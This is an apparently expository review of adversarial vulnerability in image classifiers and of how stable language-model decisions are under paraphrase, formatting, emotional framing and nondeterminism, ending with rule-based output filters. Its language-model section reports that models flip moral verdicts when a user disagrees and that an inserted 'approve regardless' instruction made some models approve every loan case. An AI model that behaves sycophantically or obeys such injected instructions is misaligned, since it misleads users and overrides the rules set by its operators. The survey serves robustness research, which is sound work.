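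But a large growth factor cannot be the whole cause, because growth matters only relative to the margin. In the measurements above, two networks on a subset of ImageNet had factors of 2,145 and 355, yet both kept about 80% accuracy under attack. On MNIST, a network with a factor of 8.8 kept higher accuracy (97.2%) than one of the same design with a factor of 2.9 (93.7%).

### Why random noise misses the boundary

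*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines why a classifier can withstand large random noise and still fail under tiny chosen changes. Its explanation starts from the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. A random perturbation of length δ in *n* dimensions therefore typically moves an input only about δ/√*n* towards the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, that is about 1/55 of the perturbation's length. The same square-root factor appears in the accumulation calculation.

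They prove a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε from the input. If a perturbation is drawn at random from a ball of radius δ, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(*n*/2)

With δ five times ε, the bound is 0.48 in two dimensions and less than 10⁻²⁷ in 3,072.

To show that high accuracy and fragility can occur together, Sutton and colleagues place each of two classes in a ball of radius 1 and separate them with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Suppose the centres are 0.2 apart, there are 3,072 dimensions, and the points are spread evenly. The balls overlap almost completely, but nearly all the volume of such a ball lies close to the flat slice through its centre, so nearly all points are about 0.1 from the boundary, on the correct side. The theorems then give the following:

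- The classifier mislabels at most about one point in ten million.
- All but about one in ten million can be pushed into error by a perturbation of length 0.2.
- A random perturbation of length up to 0.5 causes an error at most 0.1% of the time.

In this model the score changes no faster than the input does, so amplification does not cause the fragility. The gradient gives the best direction of attack, and a perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary will very probably push other points of the same class across it too.

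Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. For the first three datasets below, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the figures are medians over those networks. The last three columns cover only the pictures whose predicted class a gradient attack had changed. They give the share of these pictures whose class was also changed by at least one of 2,000 random perturbations, when the perturbations could be 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful attack.

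| Test pictures | Input values | Accuracy | Flipped by attack | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

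Resistance to noise roughly increases with the number of inputs, as the theory predicts, but the flat-boundary bound fits the numbers badly. For CIFAR-10, with random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's, the bound implies that 2,000 perturbations should flip at most about 0.02% of the pictures. They actually flipped 40.6%. One possible reason is that the attack overstated the distance to the boundary because it searched along a single gradient direction. If the true distance were half as long, about 0.3% of random perturbations would cross a flat boundary, and 2,000 trials would usually include several that did. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

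Adding large random noise to the CIFAR-10 training pictures barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and considerably lowered their accuracy. Sutton and colleagues extend this criticism to defences such as randomized smoothing, arguing that random sampling would need exponentially many trials to find a small change that flips the network's decision. Their argument applies to using noise to search for such changes in the original network. But a smoothing certificate covers a different classifier, which takes a majority vote of the network's decisions on noisy copies of the input, and its proof does not depend on finding such a change.

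The theory explains why noise misses a nearby boundary, but it assumes that the boundary is nearby. Some theorems derive fragility from the number of dimensions alone. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about classes spread over a cube, where each coordinate of an input lies between 0 and 1. If no class is too densely concentrated anywhere, then for any classifier, almost every input is either misclassified or within a fixed ℓ2 distance of an adversarial example as the number of dimensions grows. The density condition limits how well the theorem applies to photographs, which occupy a minute part of the cube. If a class fills only one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube, its density must reach at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ somewhere, and the theorem then guarantees nothing for inputs of realistic size.

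### Predictive but fragile features

Another explanation is that relying on easily altered features can make a classifier more accurate. For example, one measurement of a picture might average 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so a threshold at zero classifies 84% of pictures correctly. A second might average 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the same threshold classifies 98% correctly. Training only for accuracy will favour the second measurement, even though a change of 0.02 is enough to move it from a typical cat's value to a typical dog's.

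Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a measurement a useful, non-robust feature. It is correlated with the right label, but an attacker working within the perturbation set can destroy or reverse the correlation. Their best-known experiment tested whether image datasets contain features of this kind:

1. They took each training picture and chose a target class, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
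2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) suggests that adversarial perturbations contain patterns useful for classifying ordinary images, rather than meaningless quirks of one network. The paper perturbed training images so that an existing network would assign them to a target class, relabeled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. On unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new network scored 63.3% when the targets were random. In a stricter version, the original class determined the target, so that every dog, say, was labeled a cat.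 A network that learned the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and be wrong almost every time, but the new network scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the training data. They replaced each training picture with an unrelated one, which they altered until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the picture it replaced. A network trained normally on these new pictures had good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them again had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

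Under this account, an attack on one network often fools others because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

Some adversarial examples seem to be bugs rather than products of predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. Goh found that visible features leaking into the random-target pictures could account for a small part of the accuracy in that version. Leakage cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy in the stricter version, because the visible features there point to the wrong class. The experiments establish that fragile, predictive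 features exist and that networks use them, but not what share of adversarial examples these features cause.

### More features than dimensions

The most recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer computes. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, yet ResNet-18, a common image network, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a list of that length. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once.

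An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the reading for "cat", which the network can suppress with a small negative offset. Activating all 100 at that strength adds 0.5. These small contributions accumulate in the same way as small changes to many pixels.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one is rarely active, so varying how often features occur changes the amount of superposition. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, which causes little harmful interference. Adversarial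 training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

Gorton and Lewis could neither control superposition nor measure it directly in a real network, ResNet-18. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features chosen from a large set. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But robust networks may also discard fine detail, which could make their activations easier to reconstruct even if their features overlap just as much. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while single-step attacks raised it only to 128. They regard superposition as at least one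 cause of sensitivity to small changes, and possibly the main one, but say they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by predicting the attacks. In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They can therefore recompute the right answer after every perturbation. A linear network compresses the inputs with a matrix *W* and reads each class along its own direction, *w*. They prove that the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class *j* into class *k* is proportional to

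*W*ᵀ(*w*_k − *w*_j)

An input that is evidence for some third class should thus change in proportion to how much that class overlaps with the difference between the other two. PGD found nearly the same perturbations without using the formula. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, about 0 for unrelated ones) between the predicted perturbations and PGD's was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial example.

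The same geometry determined how often an attack made for one network also worked on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, 5% of attacks transferred, because networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common design for image networks, with a narrow layer before the scores, and checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. The networks with the strongest effect also classified poorly, with 59% accuracy against 89%. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay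 (a standard penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The weak correlation at full width supports the claim that it isn't necessary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a gap in the evidence that it is sufficient. Giving every class its own dimension removes overlap but also adds capacity, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap in a network of fixed width. The review adds that studies of adversarial training use different proxies for the number of features and observe different trends.

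Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work to non-robust features. Elimadi repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and used 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels, while the ordinary networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels. On this account, robust training reduces overlap by discarding fragile features, which leaves fewer to store.

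The design makes this outcome likely. The attack's length was roughly 1, about a tenth of the average input's length, and no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2, so an attack could overwrite any weak feature completely. The networks also had to reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so the weak features never predicted a label in the sense Ilyas and colleagues meant. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates classification and proposes testing real networks next.

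### Must accuracy be traded for robustness?

If fragile features help a classifier, giving them up should lower its accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that this loss is unavoidable in one artificial task. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

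With 10,000 weak features and means of ±0.03, the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves every mean to the other side of zero, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that reads only the strong feature stays at 95% with or without the attack. No classifier can combine the two advantages:

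1. In 5% of unaltered examples, the strong feature indicates the wrong label and the weak ones indicate the right label.
2. In 95% of attacked examples, the strong feature indicates the right label and the weak ones, which the attacker has reversed, indicate the wrong label.
3. These two groups of inputs look exactly alike but need opposite answers. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most a fifth of the first group wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the second group right.
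4. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

More training data would not help, since the limit comes from the task itself.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these are not proper adversarial examples, because after the attack the weak features together give much stronger evidence for the new label than the strong feature gives for the old one. A good classifier should therefore change its decision.

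*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* replies that the task doesn't resemble real image data, because its classes overlap and the attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class means. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the nearest class. Any change smaller than *r* leaves an input less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so the decision stays the same. But building this classifier requires knowing every input in each class, including those not yet seen.

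Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that networks with a small Lipschitz constant can still draw complicated boundaries. Rescaling a network's scores doesn't change its decisions, so 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any boundary that ordinary networks can. The researchers trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, which requires an extremely intricate boundary. Even in a 1-Lipschitz network, though, an intricate boundary can run very close to the data.

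Béthune and colleagues also find that some trade-off remains, because at a given accuracy, robustness can rise only to a certain point before further gains require more errors. For example, suppose all red inputs lie at 0 on a line, 99% of green inputs lie at 10, and the other 1% lie at −0.1. A classifier that gets every input right needs a boundary between −0.1 and 0, so no red input can have a certificate above 0.1. A classifier that misclassifies the 1% at −0.1 can put its only boundary at 5 and certify every red input to a distance of almost 5. They show that changing a setting in the training loss moves a network between these extremes.

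A robust classifier may also be impractical to learn even if one exists. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 44% on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised a TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

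*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs an extreme case in which each input is a pattern of large positive and negative numbers followed by one small number. The sign of the small number always gives the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. The pattern also determines the label, but through an arbitrary rule. A robust classifier has to use the pattern, because an attacker can flip the sign of the small number. With 100 numbers in the pattern, there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and knowing the labels of some doesn't help predict the labels of the rest. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no realistic amount of data would be enough to learn it.

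### Which explanations compete

Accumulation, amplification and high-dimensional geometry are compatible explanations of how a small change can move the scores a long way and why noise rarely does. They don't determine which features a network learns, so they are also compatible with both feature-based explanations.

The accounts based on non-robust features and on superposition partly compete, because they explain fragility differently. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a faint pattern is fragile because a small change to the picture can erase it, however the network stores it. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that matter for the decision. Training on mislabelled pictures does not distinguish the two accounts, because Gorton and Lewis expect the same result. They argue that adversarial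 perturbations carry combinations of useful features that interfere.

Two experiments would be more informative. The first is to give a network ample room for every feature while leaving a faint, predictive pattern in the data. If the pattern itself is the problem, attacks should still succeed, and if overlap is the main problem, most of them should fail. The second is to reduce overlap in a network of fixed width without lowering its accuracy, then measure its robustness. Whether overlap can be reduced this way is an open question, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

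The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues and the argument of Tsipras and colleagues count against the possibility of robust, accurate image classifiers only if their assumptions hold for real images. If they do, better training and more data should eventually stop raising accuracy and robustness together. That has not happened so far on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard is more accurate than the adversarially trained network from 2019, both on unaltered pictures and under attack. It is still much less accurate on attacked pictures than Bartoldson and colleagues estimate people to be, which suggests that further improvement is possible at this limit.

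## Stability of decisions made by language models

For a language model, testers usually replace the distance limit ε with a list of changes that should not alter the answer, such as a paraphrase, a typing error, a different layout or an irrelevant sentence. A good result applies only to the kinds of change on the list.

If the software draws each token at random, the same prompt can produce "approve" on one run and "deny" on the next. Suppose a model approves a particular loan in 90% of runs and denies it in the rest. Two runs on the identical prompt then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If a tester rewords the prompt and the decision differs from the original run 18% of the time, the rewording may have had no effect. This flip rate is therefore informative only when compared with the flip rate for identical repeats. Stability here means that the probability of each decision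 stays the same when the prompt changes slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails on repeated attempts at the same task.

Repeated sampling can show whether an edit had an effect, but not whether the edit's meaning caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone does not establish gender bias. Using two Llama models, they also tested 24 combinations of edit, medical task and model. The edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling in 14 of them, but 12 of those effects could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens.

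### Different answers to an unchanged prompt

The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so identical prompts should give identical answers. In practice they often don't, because rounding can make a total depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, a problem that also affects verification.

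*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding errors are larger in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 together and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

The order of additions can depend on the hardware and on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Changes in batch size are the main reason that answers vary. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from a post by the company Thinking Machines that the batch size varies with the load on the server. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the post, notes that many people instead blame parallel calculations, which can finish in an unpredictable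 order.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With a different system configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, the two answers can then diverge completely.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across the combinations, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, or about three of its 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, these standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

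### Decision drift and response entropy

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, use two measures alongside the flip rate. Decision drift is the approval rate under one version of the prompt minus the approval rate under another. Response entropy measures how mixed the decisions are. If *P*(*y*) is the share of responses that give decision *y*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

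The entropy of the responses is 0 bits if every response is the same, 0.47 bits if 90% are approvals, and 1 bit if approvals and denials are equally common.

Suppose a model decides 100 loan applications under two wordings:

| | Second wording: approve | Second wording: deny |
|---|---|---|
| **First wording: approve** | 40 | 10 |
| **First wording: deny** | 10 | 40 |

If a language model decides 100 loan applications under two wordings of a prompt, ten decisions might change from approve to deny and ten others from deny to approve. Both wordings then produce 50 approvals, so the drift, or change in the approval rate, is zero, and the entropy over all the decisions is 1 bit under both. The flip rate, the share of decisions that change, is 20%. If all 20 changes had gone in the same direction, the drift would have been 20 percentage points and the flip rate still 20%. A bank needs the drift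 to know whether a wording makes it more lenient, but the flip rate is more useful to an applicant whose loan depends on the wording.

### Emotional stories in rule-bound decisions

Chun and Elkins asked whether an emotional story changes a decision that explicit rules should settle. They wrote nine scenarios, three each about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. The model applies the rules itself instead of passing the facts to a logic solver. Each scenario has three conditions. In one loan scenario, the rules require a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant has 672.

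- In the emotional condition, the prompt adds a vivid story of housing insecurity and personal danger. The right answer is still to deny.
- In the neutral condition, it adds a passage of similar length about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden. The right answer is again to deny.
- In the evidence condition, the credit score rises to 700, so the right answer becomes approve.

The evidence condition is needed because a model that denied every loan would pass the other two. With three levels of emotional intensity and two writing styles, there were 162 prompts. Chun and Elkins ran each 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 on eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two Llama models.

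The drift between the emotional and neutral conditions was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.4. Chun and Elkins also express it as Cohen's *h*, which compares two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The study found an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.003, which would change an approval rate of 34% by about 0.14 percentage points. It cites values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people in comparable studies, and an *h* of 0.3 would raise the same approval rate to 49%. More intense stories did not have larger effects.

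When the evidence changed, the models gave the right new answer 82.2% of the time. Most failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether the documentation was good enough. In the financial and medical scenarios, the models were right 97–100% of the time.

The flip rate was 2.9% (194 of 6,734 matched pairs), and the flips went almost equally in both directions. Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to leftover randomness. That is plausible, but their main text gives no flip rate for identical repeats, which they could calculate from their 20 runs of each prompt.

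They then changed the set-up in ways that might expose an effect:

| Set-up | Drift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero, six models | −0.1 | −2.3 to 2.1 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to 4.6 |
| Story placed among the facts, no rule excluding it | +2.4 | −1.1 to 5.8 |
| Answers in free text instead of a fixed form | −0.8 | −4.2 to 2.8 |
| Unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723 | +0.2 | −7.3 to 7.7 |
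| Two reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to 6.5 |
| Cases with no clear right answer | +2.3 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| More persuasive stories, written by another model | +0.6 | −3.6 to 4.8 |
| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

Chun and Elkins count a drift of up to 3 points in either direction as negligible. The intervals for the main result, temperature zero and the immigration cases lie entirely within that range. The other tests found no effect, but their intervals extend beyond the range, so they cannot rule out a drift of 4 or 5 points. The third row is the most important of these, since real applications often mix personal stories with facts.

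The test with more persuasive stories has a flip rate of 43% but a drift of only 0.6 points, which the main text does not explain. If about 34% of decisions are approvals, comparing answers from unrelated cases would give a flip rate of 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or about 45%. Mismatched pairs are therefore a more likely cause of the high flip rate than real instability.

A direct order had a far larger effect than any story. Adding an instruction to approve regardless raised the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate barely changed, while DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B approved every case.

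Chun and Elkins list several limits of their study. The scenarios are few, synthetic and in English, and most have a clear right answer. Each is a single exchange, so the study doesn't test repeated appeals over a conversation. No human raters checked how moving the stories were. The human effect sizes come from other experiments, so the hundredfold difference between people and models rests on an indirect comparison. The study also didn't test attacks optimised against a model, or placing the story before the facts.

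### Changes of format

Formatting had large effects on older models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Sclar and colleagues, varied layout across 320 prompt formats and 53 tasks. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 17 percentage points, and the largest was 88. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6 points and the largest was 56. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

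Newer models vary widely in how much changes to the prompt affect their decisions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared plain, prose and table layouts of long lists of instructions. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku and two Qwen models followed the instructions about equally well in all three layouts, with scores within about 2.5 points, but Gemini Flash scored 10 to 18 points lower with prose or tables than with the plain layout. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a legal task where about half the right answers were "yes". The model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with a prompt that included worked examples and 45.5% of the time with a simpler one.

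The best format depends on the model. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on 50 electrical grid problems, and the format that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its smallest average error gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 its largest.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes. For each type of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy from the most harmful variant, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

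| Model | Typos, spacing and other word edits | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray symbols lower the accuracy of larger models less than that of smaller ones, but word-level edits still lower every model's accuracy. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering reduced its average accuracy loss under three of these edits only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the measured variation is ordinary randomness, and taking the worst of several variants exaggerates the drop. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

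### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt changes comes from how testers score answers. Suppose the correct option is B, "photosynthesis", and the model writes only "photosynthesis". A program that looks for the letter B marks this wrong. If a new prompt format changes how the model phrases its answers, measured accuracy can therefore fall even though the model still picks the right option. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without checking the answer it would write.

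Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave each option, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar cause in four models. The gap between the best and worst of five formats averaged 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in extra formatting marks, so the scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers and marked 0.7% correct. Mehta also limited answers to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning in the format that asks for it before the answer.

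A person would ignore the extra marks, so such failures are weak evidence about what a model has learned. But they matter in practice if a bank's software cannot parse the decision.

Better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. The answer's correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. On the science questions, it was the same for 86%. Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy hardly changed on those questions because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. These tests used temperature zero, so random sampling was not the cause, though rounding may have contributed.

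The judge is also a language model, and *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the judge's sensitivity to wording needs measuring too. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with a second judge, and the human checks largely agreed with the first judge. The effects of typing errors are also harder to explain away, because typing errors leave the requested answer format unchanged.

### Which changes move current models

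Careful paraphrases have little effect on overall decision rates. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about which of two things to attend to first, such as a painting or a dog in the rain. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living subject first. This comparison measures drift in the overall rate, so individual answers may still have flipped.

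Rewording that changes the emphasis can affect decisions more than plain paraphrasing. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on moral, medical and legal dilemmas. Descriptions that stressed particular values flipped 36–47% of decisions, compared with 18–22% for plain paraphrases. More vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase, which fits the weak effect of emotional stories. However, the value-laden versions may not preserve the meaning. One describes a post with "harmful ideology" as "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reasonable person might decide differently about the two.

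Many recent language models change their decisions when a user disagrees with them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for verdicts on short moral stories, then asked again after adding a line in which the user disagreed. They used the same conversation without that line as a baseline, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 Mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25.5 points more often.

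Both this study and the one by Chun and Elkins tested GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Emotional stories shifted the models' approval rates by less than 1 point, but a user's opinion raised their flip rates by 38.1 and 13.1 points, respectively. The studies differed in their tasks as well as in the text they added. Checking whether a credit score is below 680 has a definite answer, but no rule settles the moral stories.

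Huang and Zhang also measured how close each model was to a tie by asking it every question 21 times beforehand. This measure is analogous to an image classifier's margin. Across ten models, the stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers were split than on those where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten most divided questions and 17.5 on the unanimous ones. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift on either kind of question.

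Direct orders and a user's stated opinion appear to influence decisions most, although some models resist them. Typing errors typically lower accuracy by several points. The effect of a layout change ranges from slight to severe depending on the model, so developers need to test the exact model and format they plan to use. When an explicit rule settles a clear case, paraphrasing the prompt or adding an emotional story hardly changes overall decision rates. Much of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, and few tests have measured how formatting affects the newest ones.

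## Rule-based and logical filters on network outputs

A language model that decides loan applications sometimes misapplies the rule that applicants with credit scores below 680 must be denied. Ordinary code can enforce this rule by changing any "approve" for such an applicant to "deny", however the prompt is worded. An output filter like this guarantees that the system's output breaks none of the stated rules, but not that it is correct or stable. An applicant with a score of 750 may still get the wrong decision, and rewording the prompt may still flip it, because the rule permits both decisions.

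Designers can apply rules during training, in the network's last layer, or between a controller and the machine it steers.

### Penalties during training

The weakest method adds a penalty to the training loss for outputs that break a rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) derives such a penalty for logical rules. It treats the network's output probabilities as independent coin tosses and measures how likely the tosses are to satisfy the rule:

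semantic loss = −ln *P*(the rule holds)

Suppose a network gives separate probabilities that the red lamp and the green lamp are lit, and a rule requires exactly one to be lit. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the penalty is 1.35. Lowering the probability for green to 0.2 raises that probability to 0.74 and reduces the penalty to 0.30. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a network can learn from unlabelled pictures. With few labels, the method matched or nearly matched the best results of its time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures.

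A penalty only makes violations less common in training, and a new input can still produce one. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a penalty can change the solution to a problem, however carefully one tunes the penalty. For example, the number *y* that minimises −*y* without exceeding 1 is 1. Replacing the limit with a penalty of *w*(*y* − 1)² for exceeding 1 moves the minimum to 1 + 1/(2*w*), which is above 1 for every weight *w* and is still 1.005 at *w* = 100.

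### Layers that exclude forbidden answers

A semantic probabilistic layer replaces the network's last layer and gives every forbidden answer a probability of zero. As *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes it, the layer computes

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) · *c*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *q* is the probability the network would otherwise give to answer *y*, and *c* is 1 if the rules permit *y* and 0 if they don't. Dividing by *Z*, the total probability of all permitted answers, makes the results add to 1. Suppose the network gives "red only" 0.30, "green only" 0.20, "both lit" 0.45 and "neither" 0.05. The layer removes the last two, so *Z* is 0.50 and the remaining answers get 0.60 and 0.40. The decision changes from "both lit" to "red only".

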